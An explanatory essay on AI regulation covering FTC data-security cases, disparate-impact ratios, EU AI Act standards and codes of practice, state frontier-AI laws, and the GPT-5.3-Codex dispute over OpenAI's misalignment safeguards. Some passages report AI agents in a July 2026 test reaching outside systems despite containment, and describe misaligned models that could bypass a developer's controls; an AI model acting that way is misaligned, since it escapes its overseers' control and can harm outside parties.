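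Nearly all the companies the FTC accused settled. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but the FTC publishes its accusations, and other companies' lawyers could use them as a list of mistakes to avoid, such as storing card numbers in readable text. The FTC had reached 50 of these settlements by early 2014. Legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog compared the results to common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. But judges had reviewed very few of the settlements. A company may settle because a trial would cost more, so the terms reflect what the FTC wanted and the company would accept, which may be more than the law required.

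The hotel company Wyndham refused to settle with the FTC, which accused it of using easily guessed passwords and failing to install firewalls at critical points. According to the FTC, hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, stole card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that it had never received fair notice of what security the law required.

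The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected that argument in August 2015. Because the court was interpreting the statute itself, Wyndham only needed to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. It would have had a stronger claim to notice of the FTC's own standards if the court had been deferring to the agency's interpretation. Wyndham could have judged the risk of such a ruling by comparing the likelihood and size of the harm with the cost of better security, much as the Hand formula does. By the third break-in, it also had the first two to learn from.

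This reasoning may apply more widely after *Loper Bright*. If federal courts always interpret a statute for themselves, companies may seldom be entitled to more notice than Wyndham received. *Loper Bright* weakened agencies, but it could also make it harder for a company to argue that an agency should have explained the law first.

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, had more success against the FTC. Someone at the company had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing the personal information of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to create a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In June 2018, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the order was too vague to enforce.

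The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair. But the FTC's order didn't tell the company to stop doing anything in particular, even though violating it could bring heavy penalties. The court imagined a later hearing at which the FTC's expert testified that a reasonable program needed a certain safeguard and LabMD's expert disagreed. Nothing in the order would help a judge settle the dispute, so the judge would end up designing the program.

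The Wyndham and LabMD rulings came from different courts, but they are compatible. Congress can use a vague word in a statute, but an agency has to be more specific when it orders a company to change its behavior. LabMD's victory probably made the law clearer for other companies too, because from 2019 they could read FTC data security orders that listed particular safeguards, such as encryption and yearly staff training.

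The FTC has used the same power in cases involving AI. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The FTC had accused the company of failing to take reasonable precautions with a system that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. But a later commission can reverse such an order. In December 2025, the FTC canceled its year-old order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, as part of the administration's effort to remove burdens on AI companies.

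### Putting a number on harm to a group

The FTC said Rite Aid's system was more likely to make false matches in neighborhoods where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. To treat this as a separate harm, an agency has to decide how large a difference between groups is too large. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies chose a number for employment decisions when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

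Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, an agency divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The agency generally treats a result below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact." Suppose a résumé-screening program accepts 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, which is below 0.8. The program would have to accept at least 48 Black applicants to meet the rule, since 0.8 × 60 = 48.

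A low ratio doesn't by itself make the employer liable. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, has a three-step test. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes it in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The applicant must first show that a particular practice caused the difference. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity," a term the statute doesn't define. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. The four-fifths rule helps only with the first step.

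The ratio also doesn't account for the number of applicants. If a program accepts six of ten people from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is again 0.5, but a gap at least that large would occur about 37 percent of the time if the program picked nine of the twenty applicants at random. With 5,000 applicants in each group, acceptance rates of 50 and 42 percent give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, even though random selection would almost never produce that gap and 400 fewer people from the second group are accepted. The Guidelines therefore tell agencies to consider statistical significance as well.

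The result can also depend on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. If a program accepts 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.89, although members of the second group are twice as likely to be rejected. The ratio also doesn't measure how well the program finds people who can do the job, so a program that picked applicants at random would, on average, have a perfect ratio of 1.

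An employer can raise its ratio without improving its test. If the employer in the first example, which had 90 places to fill, gives ten of the white applicants' places to Black applicants, the totals become 50 and 40 and the ratio is exactly 0.8. The Justice Department's constitutional objection is based on this possibility. In June 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach unlawfully presses employers to make decisions based on race. It argued that Title VII should reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that a practice is a business necessity if it rationally serves a valid purpose.

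The Guidelines also let employers keep a test that has an adverse impact if they show that it predicts performance at work. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this option too burdensome to relieve the pressure, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study. The complaint about paperwork is fair, but a simpler way of validating a test would address it without limiting the law to likely intentional discrimination.

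The four-fifths rule's standing is now precarious. NT Lakis reports that the federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31, 2026. The National Law Review describes an EEOC plan to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by the start of December 2026, so the four-fifths rule seems to remain formally in place there, although the government's lawyers consider the Guidelines unconstitutional.

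Rescinding the Guidelines wouldn't repeal Title VII. Applicants could still sue, and the National Law Review notes that California and New York apply broader standards of their own. Employers would lose an accepted method of defending a test, so they would be less certain what the duty requires. Courts might still find the Guidelines persuasive, and the age and consistency of that interpretation count in its favor. Under *Loper Bright*, courts can also reject the Justice Department's new reading.

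Local governments can also use the same ratio without setting a minimum. New York City, for example, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit that includes these ratios. This lets applicants see how the groups compare, but the employer still has to judge whether the difference is lawful.

### Significant harm under the EU AI Act

A practice can also harm a group without treating it worse than another group. The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to a person or group, but the Act doesn't specify how much harm is significant. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's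 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban the same month. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the factors for judging whether it is significant include its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed. In one example, a wellness chatbot may encourage healthy habits, but would break the law if it manipulated vulnerable users into exercising to the point of serious injury. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to decide for themselves.

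Suppose a shopping assistant deceives two million people into spending €20 each on something they don't want. No individual loses much, but together they lose €40 million. The guidelines make the number of victims relevant, so a regulator would have a good argument that the group suffered significant harm. However, the guidelines set no minimum for the number of victims or the total loss.

This flexibility avoids one defect of the American thresholds for catastrophic risk, under which 40 injuries don't count, however likely they are. But it gives companies less certainty. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

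### Who can clarify the new state laws

The new office that will oversee New York's amended RAISE Act can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, notes that the office must first publish its proposals for comment.

The office could make the law's reporting duties much more precise. For example, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has happened. The office could specify by regulation whether an unexplained alert from a monitoring system is enough, or whether somebody has to confirm it first. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, has done similar work. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation requires banks and insurers to report certain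 incidents within 72 hours and specifies many of the safeguards they need.

The office's power over safety itself is less certain. It might be able to define a "material" risk, but it probably couldn't restore the ban on deploying dangerous models, because the legislature removed that ban. The office can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement, but the attorney general decides whether to seek the much larger penalties for breaking a safety framework or failing to report an incident. An attorney general who reads the statute differently from the office could still seek penalties against a developer that followed the office's view, although complying with a binding regulation would be a strong defense.

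California divides the work under SB 53 among several bodies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces the law. Curl expects the Department of Technology to clarify which models count as frontier models, but the department can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the legislature would then have to enact.

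SB 53's definition of a frontier developer needs revision because it counts the computing used in fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a company that adapts somebody else's large model might qualify. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, its legal status might depend on how much computing Alibaba had used, which Alibaba hasn't disclosed. Curl suggests counting all the computing but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb, but it would add another undefined term, "substantial."

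California's attorney general could issue guidance on when his office would bring a case. He plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025), so he may soon have staff who can judge technical questions. But the state generally forbids its agencies to enforce a general policy that hasn't gone through formal rulemaking. He could safely explain the law, but guidance that effectively added a requirement could be challenged.

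For the chatbot law SB 243, Curl wants the state's Office of Suicide Prevention to give guidance on the acceptable error rate for filters that protect minors from sexual content. He wants the guidance to favor strict filters. Users already complain to companies when a filter blocks too much, but a teenager who asked for explicit material is unlikely to report receiving it. Industry custom would tend to reflect this imbalance in complaints, while an agency can correct for it.

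### Does the EU Act cover a test that escapes?

There is a dispute in Europe over whether the AI Act applies at all to some dangerous tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but this exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions." It is unclear whether a test counts as real-world testing if the developer meant to contain its AI agents but they reached outside systems anyway, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

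A developer can argue that such a test remains exempt. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. On this view, a company that built a closed environment didn't intend to test anything outside it, so an escape is an accident during laboratory research. Other laws, such as those on computer crime and negligence, would then cover the damage.

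The opposing argument is that the exception keeps real-world testing regulated because such testing can affect people who never agreed to take part, and agents that break into another company's systems affect such people whatever the developer intended. The developer's reading would also favor careless companies, because those with weaker containment would have more accidents during exempt research.

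The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development," as well as from its release and use. If the research exclusion covered everything before release, the word "development" would seem to have little effect. A developer could reply that the word still covers further work on a model already on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support a broader reading of "development," because they treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run.

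Whether the exclusion for testing before release applies may depend on which model the agents were using. If the model was already on sale in Europe, the developer can't easily claim the test came before its release, though it might argue that an experimental version counts as a new model. If the model was unreleased, the exclusion is much more likely to apply. The Commission could issue guidelines on tests in which agents escape, but a company could still contest them before the Court of Justice.

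## How technical standards and codes of practice supply the detail

The EU AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or rank emergency calls. If a company follows an officially recognized technical standard for these systems, the Act presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's guidelines also help companies interpret the Act, but following them gives less assurance of compliance.

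### From a requirement to a presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have often stated only "essential" requirements and left the technical detail to standards, a policy known as the New Approach. The AI Act works the same way. For example, it requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that develops it) to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

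In 2023, the European Commission asked two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on this and other subjects, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The two organizations' members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. A joint committee of experts drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't write the text, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

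The national bodies then comment on each draft and vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the quality management draft didn't get enough support in a vote that closed in January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on July 12, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that it was the first standard written to support the Act.

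The adopted standard, EN 18286, created a presumption of conformity only once the Commission had checked it against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which it did in October 2026. If a provider now follows EN 18286, a regulator that considers its quality management inadequate has to prove it. A provider that doesn't follow the standard can still comply, but it has to show how its own method meets the Act. The presumption covers only quality management, so a provider whose procedures fully meet the standard could still have a system that is illegally inaccurate.

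### How much risk is acceptable

The Act also requires a provider to reduce a high-risk system's dangers until the remaining risk is "acceptable." CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), sets out a procedure for deciding this. The provider identifies ways the system could cause harm, both in its intended use and through foreseeable misuse. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, and compares what remains with criteria it has set itself. It must also evaluate the remaining risks together, since several small risks may add up to a large one.

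The draft states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels." Suppose two companies each sell a system that ranks a million emergency calls a year by urgency. One accepts a dangerous mistake, such as ranking a heart attack as indigestion, in one call out of 10,000, and the other in one out of 1,000. The first system would endanger 100 callers a year and the second 1,000, yet both companies could complete every step of the procedure.

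The second company isn't completely free to choose its number, because the draft tells providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art." If competing systems make a tenth as many mistakes, the company will have trouble defending its criteria. But the draft defines the state of the art as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which needn't include research that is still experimental. If every system on the market makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 calls, the requirement gives providers no reason to do better. Relying on industry custom in a negligence case has the same weakness.

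### Which measure of accuracy

High-risk systems must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard could help a lot because accuracy can be measured in several ways, and a poor measure can make a useless system look excellent. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 welfare claims are fraudulent. A system that never flags a claim is right 99 percent of the time. Another system catches nine of the ten frauds but also flags 40 honest claimants, so it makes 41 mistakes and is right only 95.9 percent of the time. A standard could require providers to report missed frauds and false accusations separately.

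Someone would still have to decide how many honest people a system may accuse for each fraud it catches. More testing can't answer that, because the answer depends on how they weigh the harm to an honest claimant against the money saved.

Work on a separate accuracy standard began only on August 4, 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. The difficulty of standardizing AI may partly explain the slow progress. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) cites random variation in AI systems' behavior, their dependence on data, and immature evaluation methods. A system that is accurate for claimants in one city may be inaccurate for those in another, even with the same code.

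### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the standards weren't going to be ready by then. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to finish them by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they asked for a small group of experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that passed its first vote to skip the second, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

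In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports. The proposal also set final dates on which the duties would start even if the standards weren't ready. The EU's legislators kept only the final dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble gives late standards as one reason for the delay, along with late guidance and slow progress in setting up national regulators.

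Each approach has a drawback. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties could have started earlier if the standards were ready earlier, so companies with experts on the drafting committee would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates prevent companies from postponing the duties by stalling the committee, but the duties also can't start sooner if the standards are finished early. Under either approach, the duties could take effect before the standards are ready.

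The schedule for the risk management standard is tight. The iTeh Standards catalog page *AI Risk Management* lists March 30, 2027 as the planned publication date. EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. At that speed, providers would have a recognized risk management standard in early July 2027, five months before the first deadline. One failed vote could use up those five months, since EN 18286 took longer than that to recover after failing one. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

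The postponement also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A provider that puts a system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it makes a significant change. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could be exempt from requirements that would apply to an identical tool released in January 2028. The law doesn't define "significant" either, which will matter a great deal for software that developers update every few weeks.

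### Trying out a requirement in a sandbox

A company can find out what a regulator expects before a standard is available by joining a regulatory sandbox set up under the Act. There, it develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision and according to an agreed plan. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't face fines under the Act, though it remains liable for damage to others. At the end, it gets a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. The Digital Omnibus adds an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

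In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) see these projects as a way to work out what abstract requirements mean. They argue that legislators can't remove all uncertainty in advance, and that some of it is useful because it gives developers, auditors and regulators room to negotiate a workable test. In their account, legal pressure makes developers change their practices, and intermediaries such as standards bodies and regulators pass the resulting evidence to the Commission, which can then adjust the rules. Fixing the details too early would interrupt that process.

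This argument is persuasive for questions that a trial can answer. A sandbox could show which accuracy measure best predicts harm to welfare claimants, and a standard written before the trial might specify the wrong one. But waiting for more evidence doesn't help decide how many false accusations are acceptable, because a trial can't answer that. Other companies also learn little from a sandbox unless the authority publishes the results.

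### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing apply to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice instead. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting, and about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, contributed comments. The final version came out in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

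Signing a code of practice gives a developer less protection than following a recognized standard. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. A developer may rely on the code to show that it complies, but signing is not enough to prove it. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the Act by some other adequate means, and can expect more questions. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

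The safety chapter adds detail to the term "systemic risk," which the Act defines broadly as a risk that comes from the most capable models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely. Such risks include foreseeable harm to public health, security or "society as a whole." The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

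The code names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. For each named risk, they define tiers, usually by what a model can do. One tier might cover models that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Signatories then decide which safeguards would make the risk in each tier acceptable, allow a safety margin, and commit not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

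That commitment goes further than anything in California's SB 53, but the company again chooses the level of acceptable risk. A developer that sets its tiers high enough may never have to stop a release. The main check is that the AI Office receives the developer's framework and a safety report on each model, and can challenge reasoning it finds weak.

### American safe harbors

American legislators have mostly attached a legal benefit to following existing standards. Two standards are especially common. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, sorts a company's work on risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for a company's overall management of AI, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them.

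The legal benefit of following a standard can take two forms. A rebuttable presumption makes the other side prove that the company was careless despite following the standard. Under a safe harbor, the company wins even if the other side could prove that it was careless.

Under Colorado's 2024 law, which was repealed before it took effect, companies that carried out the law's specific tasks would have had a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care. One task for businesses using high-risk systems was to run a risk management program, which a court would have compared with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company that broke the law would also have had a defense if it had found the violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise followed one of those frameworks.

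Texas has a similar defense, in force since January 2026. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while "substantially" complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework. This defense matters less than Colorado's would have, because the Texas law mainly bans AI built with a harmful purpose, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully, so a company that was only careless usually doesn't need a defense.

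An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could have supported a company's defense in Colorado, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the Act's, so it asked for EN 18286. According to a comparison by BSI (2026), the British standards body, which also sells certification, the ISO standard doesn't cover reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

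### Whether a good process shows that a product is safe

NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and Europe's draft on risk management all describe how a company should work, but none sets a limit on how dangerous its product may be. A company that follows them will at least have looked for hazards, assigned someone to deal with them and kept records. That is useful, since some accidents happen because nobody looked. But the company could still find a serious danger, record it and decide to accept it.

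Medical device regulators have relied for years on ISO 14971, a process standard for managing risk. It also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer, and the European AI draft borrows from it. This history is an argument for process standards, but a manufacturer of heart monitors must also meet product standards with numerical limits, such as how much electric current may leak into a patient. AI has few limits of this kind. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists standards on cybersecurity, human oversight and the evaluation of computer vision as still in development.

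A product standard with numerical limits would work best for common failures. If a system passes 30,000 realistic tests without a dangerous mistake, one can be about 95 percent confident that it makes fewer than one dangerous mistake per 10,000 uses. Showing that it makes fewer than one per million would take about 3 million tests. Even that wouldn't prove much about deliberate misuse, because attackers look for cases the testers left out. For rare catastrophes, a process standard may be the only kind anyone can write now. But a safe harbor based on it would protect companies whose models nobody has shown to be safe.

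### Private certifiers

Private bodies might write better criteria than a legislature or a committee of national standards bodies, and revise them faster. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to take part. If a developer met a certifier's "heightened standard of care," people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model could not sue the developer for damages. Ball wants certification to cover the whole company because models change too often for a certificate on any one of them to mean much.

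The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Competition could lead to better tests, but developers might also choose whichever certifier asks the least of them. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend largely on whether the government would withdraw the license of a lenient certifier with powerful clients.

The protection could also weaken a developer's reasons to do more than its certifier requires. Suppose a $5 million monitoring tool would prevent $20 million of expected harm from misuse, but the certifier doesn't require it. A developer that might have to pay for the harm has a reason to buy the tool, but a certified developer would pay for the tool and save nothing in damages. This matters less if victims would rarely win in court anyway, which may be the case when the injury resulted from a criminal's choice to misuse the model.

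### Insurers

An insurer has a better reason than most certifiers to care whether a standard works, because it pays when a certified product causes harm. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. It recommends that insurers consider which standards a customer's systems have been audited against, and that reinsurers encourage insurers to require some of those standards for coverage. A developer could then infer what "reasonable" care means from the price of its policy.

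Insurers aren't doing much of this yet. According to Trout and colleagues, most of their AI exposure sits in general policies that don't mention AI, so nobody has priced it. Records of past losses are also less useful than usual, because the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. The paper suggests using performance tests and attempts to break the system instead. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a market for AI insurance, although many of the other contributors don't work there.

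Insurance is a weak source of standards for preventing the worst disasters, because an insurer that excludes catastrophes from its policies has no financial reason to write such standards. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues think ordinary insurers couldn't cover risks such as a loss of control over AI, and suggest a fund shared by frontier developers and government support.

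### Illinois and audits without criteria

Illinois's 2026 law on frontier AI requires annual audits. Critics object that auditors would have to judge whether a developer is safe before anyone has agreed on safety criteria.

The strength of this objection depends on what an auditor is checking. If a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, an auditor can check whether it ran the tests without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The objection is strong if the auditor must decide whether those tests were adequate, because honest auditors could disagree, and the one with the most favorable view would probably get the most business.

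Criteria can also develop out of audits. US regulators began requiring independent audits of many public companies' accounts in the 1930s, before the accounting profession had issued a formal set of principles. Those principles emerged as accountants argued over particular cases. But accountants could count the cash and inspect the warehouse, while AI auditors have no comparable way to check how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Early AI audits will therefore be more reliable on whether developers keep their promises than on whether those promises are good enough.

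### Who writes the standards

In Europe, the main complaint about the standards is that industry writes them. ETUC (2025) describes standard-setting as primarily "for business and by business" and considers this normal, but wants those affected by a standard to be able to take part. A company can pay an engineer to attend years of meetings, whereas a union or consumer group may have one person covering dozens of subjects. The emergency measures of October 2025 probably made taking part harder, since they gave the most delayed drafts to a small group and removed some final votes.

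CEN-CENELEC (2026) told committee officers in a presentation that recognized societal organizations can join any working group as experts and publish opinions that every voter sees during a ballot. The consumer group ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But these formal rights don't include payment for participants' time, and the organizations are only observers on the main committee. An EU program has paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts across information technology, or roughly €7,800 each.

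The public also has trouble reading the standards and finding out how they were written. In Germany, a copy of the draft on risk management costs at least €173.40, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonized standards, and the European Commission (2024) has acknowledged that people can request them. The ruling doesn't obviously help someone who wants to read a draft while there is still time to change it.

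According to a letter from the European Ombudsman, the Commission also declined to release the drafting committee's minutes and lists of participants, citing copyright and the protection of personal data. Privacy is a reasonable ground for removing some people's names, but not for withholding the names of the companies and organizations that took part. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure the process becomes more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

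Critics also say that the committees avoid the most important questions, such as how much risk to the public is acceptable. Their defenders can answer that engineers have no mandate to decide how many callers an emergency system may endanger, or how to trade one person's rights against another's safety. That is a good reason for a committee not to choose the number, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to the company that sells the system, which also has no mandate and profits from a lenient answer. Under the Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and these create the same presumption. The Commission answers to an elected parliament, but it would have to defend the number it chose in public.

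## How companies define their own obligations

Under California's SB 53, each large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the state can enforce that duty. The developer therefore chooses both the level of risk it will accept and the wording of its own duty, and vague wording makes the duty vague.

### What the law leaves to the company

The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a framework to cover ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what the safeguards must achieve. A California Assembly committee noted that the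 July 2025 version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans."

Suppose one developer promises to have an outside laboratory test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and another promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate." If both release a model without outside testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

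SB 53 also lets companies define one of the law's terms. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and it explains in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

At a minimum, a framework has to consist of "technical and organizational protocols," and the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that doesn't publish a compliant one. A one-page statement of good intentions would probably fail, but a court would have to decide how much detail a protocol needs.

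A developer can also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company can therefore drop an inconvenient promise shortly before releasing a model and explain why a few weeks later.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, it was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The model had reached the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, including 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that it deserved the rating and applied it as a precaution.

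OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards required for a High rating in a table, alongside each capability and the harm it could lead to. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the requirements include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment."

A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions. These safeguards are supposed to stop such a model from doing serious damage while the company's own staff use it.

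The column on harms lists two dangers. First, attackers could use the model to launch many more cyberattacks. Second, in conjunction with "a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its efforts to manage every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

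The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. It argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High cybersecurity rating triggered the framework's requirement for misalignment safeguards, which OpenAI didn't appear to have in place. OpenAI answered that a model needs these safeguards only if it has High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI had already called its wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to make it more explicit. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

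Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments in 2024, was now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode. He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. After reading the documents, he wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

The wording favors the Midas Project. The clause's condition concerns the scale of internal use, not the model's autonomy. A separate entry in the framework covers long-range autonomy and requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with that ability and a High rating in any category, so the drafters knew how to make a requirement depend on autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from April 2025, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered these safeguards, ten months before the dispute began.

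OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. The safeguards are meant to prevent the harms in the neighboring column, and the only harm from misalignment listed there depends on autonomy. If the model can't act on its own for long, the safeguards may have nothing to prevent.

The two readings also overlap. The framework lists several ways to show that a model is safe from misalignment, and one is to show that it can't carry out tasks autonomously. Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might have satisfied the clause by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The readings differ in practice when nobody knows whether a model can act autonomously. The Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to show that the model is safe before using it widely, while OpenAI's lets it go ahead until it has evidence of autonomy.

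Nobody knew whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and was relying on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its spokesperson added that internal experts had confirmed the result. Outside testers' results were mixed. A US government team saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours, but in one test by the security company Irregular, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had chosen caution when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, and it is hard to see why it should have done the opposite when it was unsure about autonomy.

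### If the attorney general sued

Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework. His office told Fortune in February that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced any action by the start of December 2026. No court appears to have interpreted the clause.

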